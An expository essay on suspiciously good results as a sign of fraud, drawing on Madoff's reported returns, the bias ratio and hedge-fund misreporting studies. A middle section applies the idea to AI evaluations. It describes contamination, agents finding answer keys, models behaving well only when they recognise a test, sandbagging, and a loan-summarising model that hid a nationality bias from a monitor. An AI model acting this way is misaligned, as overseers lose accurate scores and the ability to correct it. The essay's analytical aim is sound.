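# Suspiciously Good Performance as a Warning Sign of Deceptive AI

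## What it means for a result to be suspiciously good

Investigators can catch some frauds from the results alone, such as when a fund manager reports profits that never dip or a laboratory's measurements fit its theory better than its instruments allow. The same approach might work on artificial intelligence. Companies and governments decide how far to trust an AI system largely from its test results, and both the system and the company that built it may have ways to cheat on those tests.

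Suspiciously good results are hard to judge because frauds and honest top performers want to show the same thing. A swindler who runs a fund wants to report high, steady returns, and so does a brilliant manager who really earns them. An investor who compares their records may see no difference. A good result can therefore count for or against a performer, depending on how often honest performers produce such a result and how often dishonest ones do.

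### The likelihood ratio

A suspiciously good result is a good result that is markedly more probable if the performer is deceiving than if the performer is honest. Statisticians write the comparison as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if deceiving) ÷ P(result, if honest)

At a ratio of 1 the result is no evidence either way. Above 1 it points towards deception, and below 1 towards honesty.

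A result can be very surprising without being suspicious in this sense. Charlie Munger, later Warren Buffett's partner at Berkshire Hathaway, ran an investment partnership from 1962 to 1975. It gained an average of 19.8% a year while the Dow Jones index gained 5.0%, which few honest managers ever achieve. But the yearly figures, which Buffett included in an essay on Columbia Business School's website, show losses of 31.9% in 1973 and 31.5% in 1974, followed by a gain of 73.2%. Someone inventing the figures would have no reason to include such losses, so a record like this is probably even rarer among frauds than among honest managers.

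People often consider only how unlikely a result is to happen by chance. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland tried Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse, for murdering patients. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five over comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of such a coincidence was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) use the case to explain why such a figure proves less than it seems to. It leaves out innocent causes other than chance, such as a ward that gives one nurse the sickest patients. A court also has to weigh how rare the coincidence is against how rare murderous nurses are, with perhaps a dozen proven cases a year among many millions of healthcare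 workers worldwide.

Green and colleagues compare this with the case of a California couple who won two lotteries on the same day, at odds of roughly one in 26 trillion. Nobody seriously concluded that the lotteries were rigged. Millions of people buy tickets, so it is far more likely that someone will win twice in a day than that a particular couple will.

The share of deceivers in the population is the base rate. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood ratio by simple multiplication, as long as one works in odds:

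odds after seeing the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one fund in a hundred is a fraud, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 99 before we see a fund's results. If the fund then shows a result 20 times more likely under fraud than under honesty, the odds rise to 20 to 99. That is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%, so the fund is much more suspect but still probably honest.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 funds are frauds, and 80% of the frauds and 4% of the honest funds show a certain pattern (a ratio of 20 again). A screen for the pattern flags 80 frauds and 396 honest funds, and those 396 are false positives. At these numbers, a flag is only a reason to look more closely. The probability that a flagged fund is a fraud depends heavily on the base rate. It is about 17% here, but it would be 2% if one fund in a thousand were a fraud and 69% if one in ten were.

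A second piece of evidence, equally strong and unrelated to the first, would raise the 17% to about 80%. This is why an independent check is useful, which tests the claim against a source the performer does not control, such as the bank that supposedly holds the fund's money.

In practice, the numerator of the ratio is hard to estimate. It measures how often frauds show a pattern, but the only frauds available to study are those that somebody caught.

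### Five patterns

The simplest pattern is a result that is too high compared with what rivals achieve or what the same performer achieves elsewhere. This alone is weak evidence, because some performers really are exceptional and someone has to come first.

A result is too smooth when it varies less than the activity behind it would normally cause. An honest fund's returns rise and fall with the market, and investors measure this variation by volatility, the standard deviation of the returns. Walter Schloss, another investor whose audited record Buffett published, made 21.3% a year over 28 years, compared with 8.4% for the S&P 500, but he lost money in five of those years. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud collapsed in 2008, reported hardly any losing months.

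Pass/fail results can be suspicious because they contain too few failures. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated this effect for a police line-up. Based on experiments with eyewitnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, Bayes' rule gives a probability of guilt that peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls to about 52% with thirteen.

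Thirteen witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty man only about once in 5,000 tries, whereas at a botched one they would do so about one time in four. Judging whether a result is suspiciously good therefore depends entirely on knowing how often honest performers fail. If witnesses at a fair line-up were right 99% of the time, thirteen correct picks in a row would be ordinary. The unanimity points to a broken procedure, which may not be deliberate. Gunn and colleagues mention Gregor Mendel, whose plant-breeding results match his predictions so closely that scholars have argued over their authenticity since the early 20th century.

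Sometimes the stated method could not have produced the result. A fund might claim to hold only American shares, bought outright, yet report a gain for a month in which every American share fell. Honest use of that method cannot give that result, so the bottom half of the ratio is zero, apart from clerical slips and a badly worded prospectus. This is the strongest of the five patterns, but it also requires the most from the investigator, who must understand the method well enough to know what it cannot do.

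Finally, a result may be good only under some conditions. For example, a student might score 95% on tests taken at home and 50% in the exam hall. The gap between the marks is suspicious, even though neither mark would be on its own. Honest marks also vary, for instance because of nerves, so the investigator needs enough comparisons to show that the marks vary with supervision.

### How luck imitates skill

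A high result can come from skill, luck or deception, and luck is easy to underrate. Gandel (2013), in *The 1975 Buffett memo that saved WaPo's pension*, published a letter in which Buffett asked the head of The Washington Post Company to imagine 1,000 "coin managers" competing at coin flips. After five flips, 31 of them have perfect records. If each manager flips a fair coin once a year, on average about one will still have a perfect record after ten years, since 1,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ is 0.98. The chance that a particular manager named in advance wins ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does is 62%. An investor who meets only that manager, and doesn't know about the other 999, will badly misjudge how much skill the record shows.

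Buffett's essay at Columbia Business School extends the coin-flipping contest to 225 million Americans, of whom about 215 would call twenty flips in a row correctly. He adds that orangutans would do just as well, but that if 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, one would want to know what the keeper was feeding them. The winners on his own list were similarly clustered, since they had all learned from Benjamin Graham, and he says he had identified them as superior investors long before. Auditors had checked their records, which matched the cheques their clients received.

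These are good answers. Luck is a less likely explanation if Buffett named the winners in advance, and the matching cheques are evidence that the records weren't invented. But the reader has to trust Buffett that he named them in advance, and he could trace the records of only three of the four junior colleagues at Graham's firm he starts with.

Economists have spent decades trying to separate luck from skill among mutual funds, which give them thousands of managers and long runs of monthly returns to study. They measure skill by alpha, the return beyond what a passive mix of investments with the same risks would have earned. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) subtracted each American share fund's alpha from its returns between 1984 and 2006 to simulate a world in which no manager had skill. They resampled these adjusted returns 10,000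 times and compared the spread of apparent winners and losers with the real one. Few of the real managers seemed skilled enough to cover their costs. Fama and French concluded that if many managers do have that much skill, they are hidden among the mass of managers who don't.

A rival version of this test, run on similar data, had found that a substantial fraction of funds do outperform. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried both versions on simulated funds whose skill they had set. In one simulation no fund had any skill, and a sound test would have raised a false alarm 10% of the time. The rival version did so 20% to 29% of the time, depending on which part of the ranking it examined. Fama and French's version did so only 3% to 8% of the time, but it had little power to find skilled funds when they existed. Its resampling gives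 extreme scores to funds with short histories, which makes the threshold for skill too high. With corrections, Harvey and Liu got an answer between those of the two versions.

Another dispute shows how much skill a test can miss. One widely cited analysis estimated that, after expenses, 75% of mutual funds had zero alpha, 24.4% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) simulated that method and found that it put 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% a year into the zero group, and that even 200 years of data might not be enough for accurate estimates. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, who did the original analysis, replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020) that the error rate is 32% with data from 1975 to 2018. Even by that figure, the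 method misses about a third of the funds that beat or trail their benchmark by a margin investors would care about.

Another test is whether winners keep winning. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed the 334 American large-company funds that finished 2021 in the top half of their group. Only 15 of them, or 4.5%, stayed in the top half in each of the next four years, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Yet of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers' employer, S&P Dow Jones Indices, sells the indices that compete with active managers, and its summary emphasizes the five-year figure. Neither figure is strong evidence either way. Most of the 2021 winners dropped out in a single year, 2023, which suggests that many funds held similar shares and fell behind together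 rather than independently.

Luck can also hide real skill. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) analyses a year-long investing contest in which results varied so widely that a team able to earn almost double the market's return would have had only a 14.6% chance of finishing in the top ten.

A few years of high returns are poor evidence of fraud, since a large field of honest managers will always include some who achieve them. Unusually smooth returns are better evidence. Fund returns are so noisy that specialists with decades of data still argue about how much real skill there is in fund management. A record that makes a manager's skill obvious at a glance is therefore odd, more because the noise is missing than because the returns are high.

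### Test results for AI systems

In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a system can do or how it behaves, and a benchmark is a standard set of these tests. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer questions or write computer code. A model works as an agent when it carries out a long task using tools such as a web browser. Testers can keep a trace, which is a record of everything the agent wrote and did during the task.

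Some evaluations measure capability, such as how many programming problems a model solves. Others measure conduct, such as whether it lies or tries to get around its supervisors. Some capability tests cover dangerous skills, like helping to make a weapon, and a developer who wants to release the model hopes for a low score on those. A "good" result is therefore whichever one suits the party being evaluated.

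Such results can mislead in three ways. First, the score can overstate the model's ability. This can happen through contamination, when the training data included the test questions or their answers, so the model remembers what it should have worked out. An agent may also find the answer key during the test. Second, the model may behave well only in tests. This requires some evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises that it is, or may be, in a test. Third, the model can hide a capability by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

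In investment fraud, the person who reports the returns has usually made them up. With AI, either the developer or the model can cheat. A developer can train a model on the test questions and advertise the score, in which case the model has no part in the deceit. Or the model can exploit a flaw in the test while its developer sincerely believes the result. The two cases need different remedies, because an outside examiner with secret questions would expose a developer who trained on the public ones, but would not catch a model that recognises any test and behaves well while it lasts.

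### Gaming a test and meaning to deceive

Gaming an evaluation means getting a favourable result in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that systematically tries to plant a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog with no idea of what its owner believes may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, just because whining has got it into the garden before, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

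The dog and the poker player can look alike. An observer can tell them apart by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether their behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system planned to conceal something. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed the bias. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model planned to hide it. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to know.

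Whether a model games a test out of habit or deceives on purpose hardly matters for deciding whether to believe its score. The score is wrong either way, and the likelihood ratio works equally well with "gaming" in place of "deceiving" in its numerator. The difference matters for deciding what to do next. Developers can measure a bad habit and train it away, but a model that deceives on purpose may recognise the measurement and adapt to it, so that its next results would look better while the problem remained.

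## What was wrong with Madoff's reported returns

Bernard Madoff was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, and his New York brokerage was one of the largest dealers in American shares. He also ran an investment management business that was a Ponzi scheme. He paid investors out of their own deposits and those of later investors, and made up the profits on their statements. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when investors asked for more cash than he had.

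Harry Markopolos, an options specialist, had been sending warnings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 2000. At the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), he estimated that Madoff's scheme had grown from $3–7 billion in 2000 to $50 billion by the end.

Much of Madoff's money came through feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. Madoff published no results himself, so analysts have mostly used the monthly returns of one large feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry.

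### The strategy he claimed to use

Madoff called his method a split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in 30 to 50 large American companies that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He said he also bought put options on the index, which pay out if it falls below a chosen level, the strike, and sold call options, which oblige the seller to pay out if the index rises above a higher strike. By his account, the money from selling the calls covered most of the cost of the puts.

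Suppose the shares are worth $100 at the start of the month, the put has a strike of $95 and the call has a strike of $105. For simplicity, suppose also that the two options cost the same and that the shares follow the index exactly.

| Shares at the end of the month | Put pays | Call costs | Investor has |
|---|---|---|---|
| $88 | $7 | $0 | $95 |
| $97 | $0 | $0 | $97 |
| $103 | $0 | $0 | $103 |
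| $112 | $0 | $7 | $105 |

The options cut off large gains and losses but have no effect on small ones. An honest fund using these strikes would therefore lose money in most months when the market fell, though never very much.

A manager can get smoother results by moving the strikes closer together, but this lowers the average return. If both strikes are $100, the put covers any fall below $100 and the buyer of the call takes any rise above it, so the investor ends up with $100 from the shares and options whatever the share price does. That position carries no risk, so it earns only as much as a Treasury bill (a short-term loan to the government).

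### Ordinary returns, extraordinary smoothness

In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) compared Fairfield Sentry's reported results with what the strategy could have earned between December 1990 and October 2008. They simulated an investor who held the S&P 500 index and each month bought a put 5% below the current level and sold a call 5% above it. They priced the options with the Black-Scholes formula and ignored trading costs.

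The last column of the table gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility. The figure for the index is approximate.

| | Return per year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.657 |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | 0.35 |

The simulated strategy earned more than Fairfield Sentry reported, but its returns were more than four times as volatile. An investor who looked only at Madoff's average return would have found nothing odd.

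The simulation overstated the strategy's return because it priced puts and calls using the same volatility. In practice, investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so the market prices of puts implied an average volatility of 20.34%, compared with 14.92% for calls. Anyone following Madoff's strategy would therefore have bought relatively expensive puts and sold relatively cheap calls. When Bernard and Boyle used these market prices, the return fell by about five percentage points, to between 6% and 7%.

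Madoff was therefore reporting about four points a year more than a realistic version of his method would earn, which makes his average look less ordinary. But a trusting investor could still attribute the difference to good stock-picking, and the index itself returned nearly as much as he did. Earning that return with so little volatility is much harder to explain. Bernard and Boyle cite work by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang, who could match both the return and the volatility only by assuming that Madoff's choice of shares added 8.5% a year, even before allowing for realistic option prices. As Bernard and Boyle point out, someone who could pick shares that well would not have needed to buy so much protection.

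They also worked out theoretical limits for the strategy and called Madoff's claimed returns "theoretically impossible". In their example, the market has an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 20%, and the risk-free rate is 4%. The strategy's Sharpe ratio over a year then cannot exceed 0.31, whereas Fairfield Sentry reported 2.47.

This is a strong result, but it applies only to someone who follows the strategy mechanically in a market that fits the model, not to a manager who really can pick shares or time the market. Even their own simulation had a Sharpe ratio of 0.657, nearly twice the index's, which should be impossible under their theory. Still, no plausible adjustment of this kind would raise the ratio from 0.31 to 2.47.

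The trade press had noticed the same oddity years earlier. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) compared Fairfield Sentry with other hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors. Fairfield Sentry ranked 240th by return but 10th by Sharpe ratio among 423 funds with five years of returns. It had the best Sharpe ratio, 3.4, among the 41 funds that had reported since July 1989.

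Two of the 41 funds had even lower volatility, though. Both were market-neutral funds, which balance bets on some shares with bets against others so that movements in the whole market largely cancel out. Smooth returns can be honest if the method produces them, but Madoff claimed to own a basket of shares with protection only against the larger falls.

Gateway, a public mutual fund with a similar strategy, was a better comparison. It had been far more volatile over the same period and had earned less. More than a dozen traders, consultants and fund managers told the magazine that Madoff's consistency puzzled them, though not all of them doubted that he could earn the returns.

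Madoff replied that his returns looked smooth only in monthly figures, and that within a month the volatility was "all over the place". Even if that were true, it would do little to explain his record, because the monthly figures for Gateway and the other funds showed plenty of bad months.

### The bias ratio

Fairfield Sentry also had fewer losing months than even its low volatility would explain. Its returns averaged 0.84% a month, with a monthly volatility of 0.71%. If they had followed a bell curve, about 25 months out of 215 would have been negative. *The Bias Ratio As A Hedge Fund Fraud Indicator* (van Dyk, van Vuuren and Heymans, 2014) reports only ten in a 215-month record covering almost the same years.

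Adil Abdulali, a risk manager at the investment firm Protégé Partners, devised a measure for this kind of gap. Investors dislike losing months, so a manager who has some freedom in valuing the fund's assets will be most tempted to use it when the month has ended just below zero. A small change then turns a loss into a gain. Do this often enough, and the fund will have too many small gains and too few small losses. The bias ratio compares the two:

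bias ratio = (number of months with a return from 0 to +σ) ÷ (1 + number of months with a return from −σ to just below 0)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the fund's monthly returns. The 1 prevents division by zero when the fund has no small losses.

Take a fund with these returns over a year, in per cent:

1.5, −1, 3, 1, −1.5, 4, −1, 1, −3, 1.5, 1, −1

The standard deviation is about 2.0. Five months fall between 0 and 2.0, and four fall between −2.0 and 0, so the bias ratio is 5 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1. If the manager reports each of the three 1% losses as a 0.2% gain, the standard deviation only falls to about 1.8, but the record now has eight small gains and one small loss, so the ratio rises to 8 ÷ (1 + 1) = 4. The manager hasn't changed the worst month, so the record still appears to report losses honestly.

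The same calculation can be done with the monthly returns of another Madoff feeder, the Broyhill All-Weather Fund, which appear in the SEC's copy of Markopolos's files (2001) and run from January 1993 to March 2000. Of the 87 returns, 24 fall between zero and one standard deviation above zero, and two fall within one standard deviation below zero, so the ratio is 24 ÷ (1 + 2) = 8. The S&P 500's ratio was roughly 1.8 over the same months, when shares did unusually well.

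A high bias ratio partly reflects a high average return with low volatility. A bell curve with Fairfield Sentry's average and volatility would have a bias ratio of about 3. But *The Madoff Case* (Douady, Abdulali and Adlerberg, 2009) reports that the fund's actual ratio was between 6 and 7 from August 2005 onwards, whereas most comparable funds scored between 1 and 3. So the bias ratio reflected something that the Sharpe ratio does not measure.

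Douady and colleagues also compared the two measures as ways of finding fraud. The bias ratio flagged 20 of 2,281 hedge funds that trade shares as suspicious, and the Sharpe ratio flagged 78 of 1,952. Both groups included the same six "identified frauds". That leaves 14 other funds flagged by the bias ratio, or 0.6% of the rest, and 72 by the Sharpe ratio, or 3.7%. An investigator using the bias ratio would have had far fewer funds to check before reaching Madoff.

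However, the six frauds were Madoff's fund and its feeders, so they amount to one fraud, and we can learn very little from them about how often the bias ratio would catch others. The two samples also cover different periods, and Douady and colleagues already knew where Madoff's funds fell when they set the cutoff between normal and suspicious. Douady and Adlerberg had a commercial interest too, because they worked for Riskdata, which sells software that calculates the ratio.

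They report two other frauds that the ratio would have flagged. Bayou, which admitted in 2005 to making up its returns, had a ratio of 6, and Beacon Hill's Safe Harbor fund, where investigators uncovered fraud in 2002, had a ratio of 7. These cases strengthen the evidence for the ratio, but three frauds are still very few.

Abdulali had published the bias ratio by 2006, and Riskdata was promoting it in The Hedge Fund Journal's *Return Smoothing Practices* (2007), more than a year before Madoff's scheme collapsed. The measure was therefore not invented to fit his case. The article describes a test on 1,011 funds and market indexes, in which 30% of the funds trading very illiquid assets had a bias ratio above 15. Such assets, which include some mortgage securities, rarely change hands, so managers must estimate their prices.

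Riskdata took this as proof that many of those funds were manipulating their returns. But estimated prices move less than market prices even when the manager is honest. A fund that keeps its money in Treasury bills would also have a very high ratio, because it rarely has a losing month. Van Dyk and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

The innocent explanations are weak in Madoff's case. He claimed to hold some of the most heavily traded shares in the world, whose prices anyone could look up in a newspaper, so he had no need to estimate their value. He said he often moved the money into Treasury bills while waiting for opportunities, which would have raised the ratio honestly. But the longer he held Treasury bills, the harder it is to explain how he could have earned 10% a year.

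### Markopolos's checks

In late 1999, Markopolos's employer, Rampart Investment Management in Boston, wanted to sell a product like Madoff's and asked him to reproduce it. He says in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009) that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page description of the strategy and its returns, and that he had proved it mathematically in less than four hours.

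When he took his analysis to the SEC in May 2000, he was more careful and offered three possibilities: Madoff was extremely talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something other than the stated strategy, or the whole fund was a Ponzi scheme. Some of his checks rule out talent or luck much better than others, so this section covers them from weakest to strongest.

The weakest is that he couldn't reproduce the returns. Rampart had run a similar product for years, which earned about two-thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk, and which lost money when the market fell. Madoff was claiming 80% of the return, also with a third of the risk. (Markopolos was being too generous here. Madoff's monthly volatility of 0.83% works out at about 2.9% a year, less than a quarter of the market's, but the submission gives 4.32%.)

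But rivals would also fail to copy a manager who was brilliant. Madoff explained his returns this way in the 2001 article, crediting his technology, his experience and the information he got from handling so many customers' orders.

Later attempts are more convincing because they didn't depend on one competitor's ability. Douady and colleagues simulated the strategy using options with a wide range of strikes and lifetimes from two days to two months, and the best version only matched the S&P 100. *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*, a Risk.net article, mentions that at least one major European dealer had the same problem. But these simulations also leave out any skill at choosing shares or timing the market.

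Markopolos also objected that Madoff's returns were too weakly correlated with the market. He put the correlation at 6%, where 100% means perfect step, and says he would have accepted anything between 30% and 60%. He seems to have misread the figure. Bernard and Boyle, citing his own 2005 submission, give 0.06 as the fund's beta and 0.3 as its correlation. Beta measures how far a fund typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the fund's volatility to the market's. For a fund with less than a quarter of the market's volatility, a correlation of 0.3 gives a beta of about 0.07, close to the reported 0.06.

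The correlation between Madoff's reported returns and the S&P 500 was probably just inside the range that Markopolos considered normal. The monthly returns in the file he gave the SEC have a correlation of about 0.4 with the index. Van Dyk and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.014 for Fairfield Sentry, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

A correlation with the market of 0.3 or 0.4 is still low for this strategy. In Bernard and Boyle's example, the correlation is always above 0.73. Markopolos also reasonably asked where the profits were coming from, since dividends on the shares brought in less than 1% a year. But a low correlation does not rule out talent, because someone who successfully moved in and out of the market could honestly have one.

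The number of losing months is better evidence. Madoff reported only three in 87 months, while the S&P 500 fell in 26. In all but three of those 26 months the market fell by less than 5%, so a put with a strike 5% below the market would have paid nothing. Madoff reported a gain in 23 of the 26. In August 1998 the S&P 500 lost 14.58% and he reported a gain of 0.30%. In January 2000 it lost 5.09% and he reported a gain of 2.72%.

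This effectively rules out luck. If Madoff had an even chance of making money in each falling month, he would have made money in 23 or more of the 26 only about once in 23,000 tries. But as with the nurse's cardiac arrests, there are innocent explanations other than chance. The obvious one is that he could tell when the market was about to fall. Investors believed this, and one told Markopolos that Madoff had sold everything before the declines of 1998 and 2000.

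That explanation has two problems. The first is that Madoff would have had to see almost every fall coming well in advance, because he told Institutional Investor that he took one or two weeks to build up or sell his positions to avoid moving prices.

The other problem is the small number of stocks. Markopolos points out that if a fund holds equal amounts of 33 stocks and one company collapses, the fund loses about 3%, and a put on the whole index does nothing to prevent it. Avoiding every such loss for seven years would take a second kind of foresight, about which companies will collapse. This is not strictly impossible, but the manager would have to be almost perfect at two things that hardly anyone has been shown to do reliably.

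Markopolos's check on the options market is even stronger, because it does not depend on how talented Madoff was. The marketing material said the options covered the full value of the shares, so a fund of $3 billion to $7 billion needed puts and calls on that amount. Markopolos found that 102,745 S&P 100 call contracts existed on 2 May 2000. Each covered $100 times the index level of 776.75, for a total of about $8 billion. The puts covered about $9.5 billion.

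Madoff would therefore have needed between 38% and 88% of all existing calls. Markopolos concluded that there were not enough options, partly because he thought the strategy would need extra ones for continual adjustments. That slightly overstates the basic arithmetic, since even $7 billion is less than $8 billion. But other traders would almost certainly have noticed a customer of that size and traded against him. By October 2001 Markopolos estimated the fund at $12 billion to $20 billion. That was more than the entire market had covered in May 2000, so even a highly skilled manager could not have run the strategy at that size in that market.

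An honest manager could have bought the options privately from banks. Such "over-the-counter" contracts do not appear in the exchange's figures, and the 2001 article reports that Madoff claimed to use them almost entirely. This weakens the check considerably, but an investigator can still ask the bank on the other side of each trade whether the contract exists.

The best check was to compare Madoff's paperwork with an outside record. In an April 2008 email headed *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, Markopolos told the SEC about an investor who had asked Madoff for his trade tickets and compared them with the public feed that lists the time and price of every option trade on the American exchanges. None of the tickets matched, and the investor withdrew a large amount of money.

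Talent cannot explain the mismatch between the tickets and the feed, because a brilliant manager's trades appear on the feed like anyone else's. Private contracts would be missing from it for innocent reasons, so the test is conclusive only for tickets for supposed exchange trades. Markopolos also heard the story third-hand. Still, checking tickets against the feed is a much better method than any analysis of the monthly returns, because it tests whether the trades happened at all.

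After Markopolos ruled out an honest split-strike conversion, he still could not rule out that the profits were real. Madoff's brokerage saw its customers' orders before they reached the market, so he could have been buying shares just ahead of them and selling once the orders had raised the price. This is called front-running. It is illegal, and the options strategy would have been a cover story for it. Markopolos calculated that front-running might earn 3 to 12 cents a share, enough for returns of 30% to 60% a year on the money he then thought Madoff was managing.

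Markopolos came to doubt that Madoff was front-running mostly because of how Madoff behaved. On a trip to Europe in 2002, Markopolos met 14 private banks and fund managers who all boasted that Madoff had closed his fund to new investors but would make an exception for them. A front-runner has no reason to want more money, because larger trades lower the returns and increase the risk of getting caught, whereas a Ponzi scheme needs new deposits to survive. As his estimates of the fund's size rose, Markopolos also found it harder to believe that the brokerage's customers would not have noticed front-running. Even so, he still gave it "a slight chance" in a November 2005 message, which two SEC examiners, Lamore and Nee (2005), discussed under the subject line *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*.

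## Screening thousands of funds for fabricated returns

Markopolos began with one suspicious fund and spent years on it. A regulator has thousands of funds to watch and can look closely at only a few. *Discontinuities in Returns* (Chan, 2021) notes that the SEC examined just 321 hedge fund managers in 2006. A quick statistical screen could help regulators decide where to look first. The easiest data to screen are the monthly returns that many hedge funds report to commercial databases.

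### Too few small losses

Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, pooled the monthly returns of hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses. If returns follow a smooth curve, a gain of 0.2% should be about as common as a loss of 0.2%, because nothing in the markets changes abruptly at zero. Researchers call the sudden jump at zero a kink. The bias ratio measures the same imbalance in a single fund.

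The kink appeared in funds of all ages, both closed and still running, so it probably didn't come from how the databases select funds. The two main remaining explanations were that managers were good at avoiding small losses or that they reported small losses as gains.

Bollen and Pool had two reasons to favour misreporting as the explanation for the kink. The first was that the kink was absent in the three months ending in an audit. Real skill at avoiding small losses would produce it in those months too, but managers who round losses up have good reason to stop when an auditor is about to check their valuations.

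The other reason was that the kink disappeared when they measured returns over two-month periods. Suppose a fund loses 0.3% in May and gains 1% in June. The manager overvalues some assets and reports a gain of 0.1% for May. June then starts from an inflated value, so if the manager stops cheating, the fund can report a gain of only about 0.6% for June. The two-month gain is 0.7% either way, because the manager has only moved part of June's profit into May to hide the loss.

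*A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry* (Bollen and Krepely, 2006) describes traders at National Australia Bank who did much the same thing on a larger scale. Their pay depended on profit targets, and they had found a way to enter false transactions in the bank's records. In October 2002 they made about A$8.9 million but reported only about A$1 million, because they needed the rest to cancel earlier overstatements. Over the next 14 months they overstated their results nine times, and in five of those months they reported a profit when they had lost money. The losses had reached A$360 million when the bank announced them in January 2004.

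### Innocent causes of the kink

Fees can also produce a kink. A hedge fund typically charges investors 15% to 20% of profits but doesn't refund a share of losses. With a 20% fee, a fund that gains 1% reports 0.8%, while a fund that loses 1% reports the whole loss. All gains of up to 1.25% before the fee therefore fall between 0 and 1% after it. If gains and losses near zero were equally common before fees, funds reporting honestly would still show about 25% more gains than losses in the bands next to zero.

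Jorion and Schwarz tested this explanation in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?* using funds that charged no such fee. These funds' returns had no kink until Jorion and Schwarz subtracted a hypothetical fee. Among funds that bet for and against easily traded shares, the kink was absent from returns before fees.

Funds with less liquid assets still had a kink before fees, though a smaller one. Jorion and Schwarz attribute it to the assets themselves, partly because bond yields rarely fall below zero. They point out that mutual funds holding assets other than shares also have a large kink, even though their managers cannot manipulate the prices. But illiquid assets are also the easiest to misvalue on purpose, so a kink in hedge funds that hold them could come from the assets or from manipulation.

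Chan found another innocent cause of the kink, income such as dividends and rent, in the confidential filings of Australian pension funds. The filings separate this income from capital returns, which come from changes in the value of the assets. A manager who inflates valuations would distort the capital returns, but in 12,412 quarterly results the kink appeared only when Chan included income. Total returns were about 1.47 times as common just above zero as just below it. For capital returns alone, the ratio was 1.13, which was not statistically different from 1.

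This happened because funds with capital losses tended to receive more income. A fund whose assets had fallen by 1% received an average of about 1.2% in income, enough to turn the loss into a small gain. Chan found a similar kink in the returns of individual American shares in the months when they paid dividends, even though shares have no fund manager who could fabricate their returns.

Chan's results weaken the argument from two-month returns, because they suggest that adding periods together blurs a kink whatever caused it. In the pension funds, the kink was obvious in three-month returns, weaker in six-month returns and gone in nine-month returns, although nobody had moved profits from one period to another. The results don't show that dividends caused the kink that Bollen and Pool found, since pension funds differ from hedge funds in many ways.

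The kink's disappearance just before audits is harder to explain innocently, because neither fees nor dividends offer an obvious reason for it. Chan objects that the kink persists in pension funds and mutual funds that have regular audits, but could not compare the months before an audit with other months, as Bollen and Pool did. So some hedge fund managers probably were rounding up their losses, but the size of the kink is a poor measure of how many did. InvestmentNews' *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized* reported Bollen and Pool's estimate as about 10% of firms, which is likely too high if fees and illiquid assets produced part of the kink.

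### Flags for individual funds

A regulator can't use a kink in the pooled returns to identify which managers to investigate. In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, Bollen and Pool (2012) therefore proposed a set of flags that an investigator can calculate from one fund's record.

One flag is a kink at zero in the distribution of the fund's own returns. The test compares the number of returns in a narrow band just below zero with the average of the bands on either side. A fund with five years of history has only 60 monthly returns, so each band may contain just a few, and one or two months can change the result.

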